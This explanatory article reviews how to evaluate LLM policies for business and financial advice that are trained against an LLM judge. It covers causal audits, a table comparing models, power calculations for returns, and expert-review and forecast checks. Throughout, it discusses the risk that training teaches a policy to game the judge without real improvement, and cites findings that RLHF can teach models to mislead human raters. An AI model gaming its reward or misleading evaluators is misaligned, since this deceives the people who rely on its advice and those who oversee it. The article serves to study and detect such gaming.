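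Suppose an action raises average growth from 5% to 10% in a group where a quarter of the businesses take it. The outcome model correctly predicts 5% without the action but only 8% with it, so it estimates an effect of 3 percentage points. Businesses that took the action grew 2 points more than predicted, on average. Dividing this by the propensity of 0.25 gives a correction of 8 points for each of them, or 2 points averaged over the whole group, which raises the estimate to the correct 5. If the propensity model had wrongly estimated 0.5, the correction would have been 1 point and the estimate 4. If the outcome model were correct, its prediction errors would average zero and the wrong propensity would not bias the estimate.

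This protection does not hold when both models are wrong, which Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025) consider the normal situation in applied work. In *Rescuing double robustness*, they show that the errors can then compound and make the result worse than that of either simpler method.

### How the judge and the audit rank the systems

Ben Shoham and colleagues evaluated six systems, each with five runs on 500 businesses. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

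| System | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated lift | Advice with a negative estimated effect | Average effect of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 9.514 | 0.0228 ± 0.0017 | 15.5% | −0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.457 | 0.0170 ± 0.0024 | 19.4% | −0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 | 0.0104 ± 0.0031 | 23.2% | −0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 | 0.0082 ± 0.0056 | 32.7% | −0.124 |
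| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 | 0.0028 ± 0.0028 | 32.0% | −0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the judge) | 8.982 | −0.0025 ± 0.0018 | 36.2% | −0.116 |

The trained policy ranks first on every measure. If the records express growth as a fraction, its lift of 0.0228 means 2.28 percentage points more growth in gross profit than other actions on the list would bring. Training raised the lift by 34%, which is evidence that the policy had not only learned to game the judge, since that would have raised its score but not its lift.

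Among the five systems not trained on this judge, the judge's score was a poor guide to estimated lift, with a rank correlation of −0.30. The untrained model ranked last by judge score but second in the audit. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its own advice the third-highest score, but that advice had a negative estimated lift. Five systems are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results don't support using the rubric score as a substitute for profit.

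The researchers argue that this disagreement shows the audit isn't a proxy for the judge. They are right, but it doesn't show that the audit is accurate, because an inaccurate audit would also disagree with the judge.

They also emphasise that the trained policy has about twice the lift of the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the untrained model was already 0.0066 ahead of it, which is 53% of the trained policy's 0.0124 lead. Training against the judge added the remaining 0.0058.

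### How far to trust the estimated lift

The main weakness is that the records may omit factors that influence both actions and profits. An owner who has just won a large contract may hire staff before the contract shows up in the accounts. The estimator would then attribute the growth from the contract to the hiring. As *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) points out, combining two models doesn't help when both lack the same variable.

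Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested such methods by trying to recover the results of 663 randomised Facebook advertising experiments from observational data. They had more than 5,000 features per user and used deep learning for both the propensity and outcome models. The median effect on final outcomes such as purchases was 5% in the experiments but 24% by the better observational method. For earlier steps, such as page views, the figures were 29% and 83%.

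Observational estimates have done better in other fields. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites a review of medical studies that found little evidence of consistent differences between observational estimates and randomised trials. Business owners' decisions may be easier to model than Facebook's ad auctions, but the Intuit study has no randomised result to compare its estimate with.

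Ben Shoham and colleagues use the audit only to rank policies, not to predict profits. A bias shared by all the actions would leave the ranking intact, but a bias affecting one popular action would not. For example, suppose training made the policy recommend price increases 20 percentage points more often, in place of an action whose estimated effect is 0.03 lower. That change alone would raise the lift by 0.006, slightly more than the whole gain from training. If an omitted factor caused the 0.03 difference, the gain would not be real.

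The confidence intervals reflect how much a policy's advice varies between runs while the estimated effects stay fixed, so they don't account for errors in those estimates. An error in the estimated effect of price increases would shift all five runs in the same direction and leave the interval just as narrow.

Leaving out unmatched advice could also distort the comparison. If a fifth of the trained policy's advice matched no action and had no effect on profit, its average lift would fall from 0.0228 to 0.0182, only just above the untrained model's. The share of unmatched advice for each system would show how serious this is.

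Because the audit looks up effects by group, two businesses with the same propensity for an action receive the same estimated effect, even if the action suits only one of them. A policy could score well in the audit by giving every business the same few generally profitable recommendations, without tailoring its advice. A simple program that always recommended the action with the highest estimated effect would be a useful baseline, because a policy that couldn't beat it would have shown no skill at reading accounts.

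A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends several checks for financial applications, including A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system. But detecting a small effect requires a very large trial. If growth in gross profit has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across businesses, detecting the 0.58-point gain from training would take about 117,000 businesses in each group, even if every owner followed the advice. A narrower outcome, such as whether the cost targeted by the advice fell, should vary less and so require fewer businesses.

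The study also covers one company's data and one goal, gross profit. Its researchers work for the company that built the model, and outsiders can't repeat the audit without the underlying records.

### What market returns can prove

A stock picker doesn't need a causal model to estimate its results, because anyone can observe the returns on its picks. The difficulty is separating skill from noise. Suppose a portfolio beats its index by an average of *m* a year, and this excess return has an annual volatility of *s*. After *T* years, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*T*. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore

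*t* = (*m*/*s*) × √*T*

The ratio *m*/*s* is the *information ratio*. A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

| Information ratio | *t* after 4 months | *t* after 1 year | *t* after 4 years | Years to reach *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1 |

In a four-month test like Sun and colleagues', a policy would need an information ratio of about 3.5 to reach the threshold. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applies the same formula to the Sharpe ratio and finds that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach it. In Gencay's test, a well-documented trend-following strategy returned 55% over nine years but had a t-statistic of only about 1.5.

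Showing that training helped is harder still, because the trained policy must be compared with the untrained model, not the index. If the trained policy earns 2% a year more and the difference has a volatility of 5%, the ratio is 0.4 and the test needs 25 years of returns. The formula also assumes that returns in different periods are independent. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) notes that scaling by the square root of time can mislead when they aren't.

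A result chosen as the best of several needs even stronger evidence. Gencay had an AI agent devise 100 trading strategies. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the period used to select it, but only 0.18 over the next four years. A developer who saves 24 checkpoints and picks the one with the highest return could likewise pick one that did well by luck. If the checkpoints were independent and had no skill, the best one's t-statistic would average nearly 2. The figure would be lower in practice because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. The developer should still choose the checkpoint on one period and test it on another.

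Statistical tests can't detect leaked information either. Gencay gave one strategy access to the next day's returns, and the strategy passed every test, with a Sharpe ratio of 51.5 in the held-out period. A language model that has memorized which stocks rose has a weaker version of the same advantage.

Published tests often don't meet these requirements. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 75 papers that tested trading with language models. The median test lasted 12 months, long enough to confirm an information ratio of 2 but not of 1. Half the papers deducted no trading costs. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training data ended, and 50 of those did not control for what the model might remember. Zhang sells research tools in this area and used language models to classify the papers, though a script checked that every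 supporting quotation was genuine.

If a policy had only learned to score well with the judge, its returns would be about the same as the untrained model's. With four months of returns, a developer could not distinguish this from a real but moderate improvement.

### Checks that give an answer sooner

Each of the other checks should include both the trained and untrained models, because a good result for the trained model may only mean that the untrained model was already good.

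| Check | Main cost | Blind spot | Likely result if the policy had only learned to please the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical questions that a rule can check | Low once someone has written the questions | Judgement, omissions and the choice of action | Accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Blind expert review | Many hours of expert time | Persuasive errors that experts also miss | Experts see no improvement, or prefer only the writing |
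| Forecasts of events after the training data end | Waiting for the outcomes | Whether the explanation is sound | Forecasts are no more accurate |
| Tasks with expert labels | Expensive labels, then cheap to repeat | Anything outside the labelled tasks | Agreement with the labels doesn't improve |

**Rule-checked questions** work only where there is one right answer. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) graded one professional's valuation of a company against another's, and the median score was 0.33 out of 1. In 14 comparisons based on the same year's accounts, the two share-price estimates never agreed within 10%. A program that marked a policy wrong for differing from one analyst would therefore fail many professionals too.

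Their benchmark instead uses programs to check mechanical properties, such as whether a balance sheet balances, and compares some assumptions with the range that professionals use. All 24 AI systems they tested were better at the mechanics than at financial judgement. The median gap was 26 points out of 100, compared with 3.6 for senior analysts. Fine-tuning an AI system on the benchmark's training tasks improved its valuations but did not close the gap. A higher score on numerical questions is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, though a drop in the score is still a clear warning.

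**Blind expert review** can assess judgement, but its usefulness depends on the review format. In *FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), three senior finance professionals rated 75 fluent AI-written reports from 1 to 5 on readiness for use, and every report got a 1. A developer using this scale could not have distinguished a policy before training from the same policy after it. Some of the reviewers' complaints also concerned page layout and missing publisher details, which matter little for a short recommendation.

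Asking experts which of two answers is better avoids this problem. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a good procedure, although its three analysts compared grading rubrics rather than financial advice. The organisers reassigned the anonymous labels for each question, alternated the order of the rubrics and told the analysts to ignore writing style. Even so, pairs of analysts agreed on only 26 to 36 of the 45 questions, so a developer should use several experts and report how often they disagree.

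*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used blind pairwise comparisons to check a policy after reinforcement learning. On 50.7% of prompts, most human raters preferred the trained policy, and on 8.7% most preferred the original. LLM judges chose the trained policy on 63.3%. The raters were not experts and the tasks were not financial, but the result shows that people can confirm that a policy improved while finding the improvement smaller than LLM judges do.

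Replacing the experts with more language models would save money but make the check much less independent. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges mostly agreed with medical specialists about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'.

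People can be fooled as well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on an imperfect reward made people more likely to approve its wrong answers. The increase was much smaller when training rewarded only correct answers. Financial experts should therefore have the original accounts and enough time to check the figures.

For Intuit's policy, experts could compare the advice twice, once in full and once with only the recommended action shown beside the accounts. If they preferred the trained policy's full answers but not its bare recommendations, training with the judge would have improved how it writes advice but not which actions it chooses. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on a preference rate is about seven percentage points.

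**Forecasts of later events** stop the policy from relying on remembered outcomes, and they don't have to involve a portfolio. A developer could ask both models whether the operating margin of each of 500 companies will rise next quarter. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of each model's accuracy would be at most 2.2 percentage points. Companies share the same economy, so the true uncertainty is larger and the developer should repeat the test over several quarters. That is still much faster than waiting years for returns to become informative. A correct forecast can have a bad explanation, so this test complements the expert review.

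**Expert-labelled tasks** turn professional judgement into questions that a program can mark. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six such tasks, which researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs took from investors' daily work. Three involve judging whether a news article matters to an investment professional, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The other three involve separating new analysis from boilerplate in documents and emails.

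Frontier models averaged about 50% accuracy with simple prompts, and the best reached 78.2% with prompts that experts helped write. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, from 44.8% to 84.7% on held-out examples, which shows that a model can learn these distinctions. But the training appears to have used the labels and not a judge's opinion, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn them from a judge.

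Label quality was critical. The team first bought labels from non-experts and found many were wrong. To save expert time, they trained a model on those labels and sent experts only the training examples where the model disagreed with the label. This catches isolated mistakes, but if the labellers repeatedly made the same mistake, the model could learn it and agree with them. A developer building a final test should also have experts check a random sample of the labels on which the model and the labellers agree.

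The labels also reflect one firm's interests. For example, an article about a small stock market listing is financially relevant but of little interest to Bridgewater's macroeconomic investors. Sorting such articles correctly would reveal little about whether a policy gives good business advice. For a policy like Intuit's, experts could instead mark the most important problem in each of several hundred sets of accounts. If training had only taught the policy to get higher scores from the judge, it would identify that problem no more often than the untrained model, however many figures and risks it mentioned.
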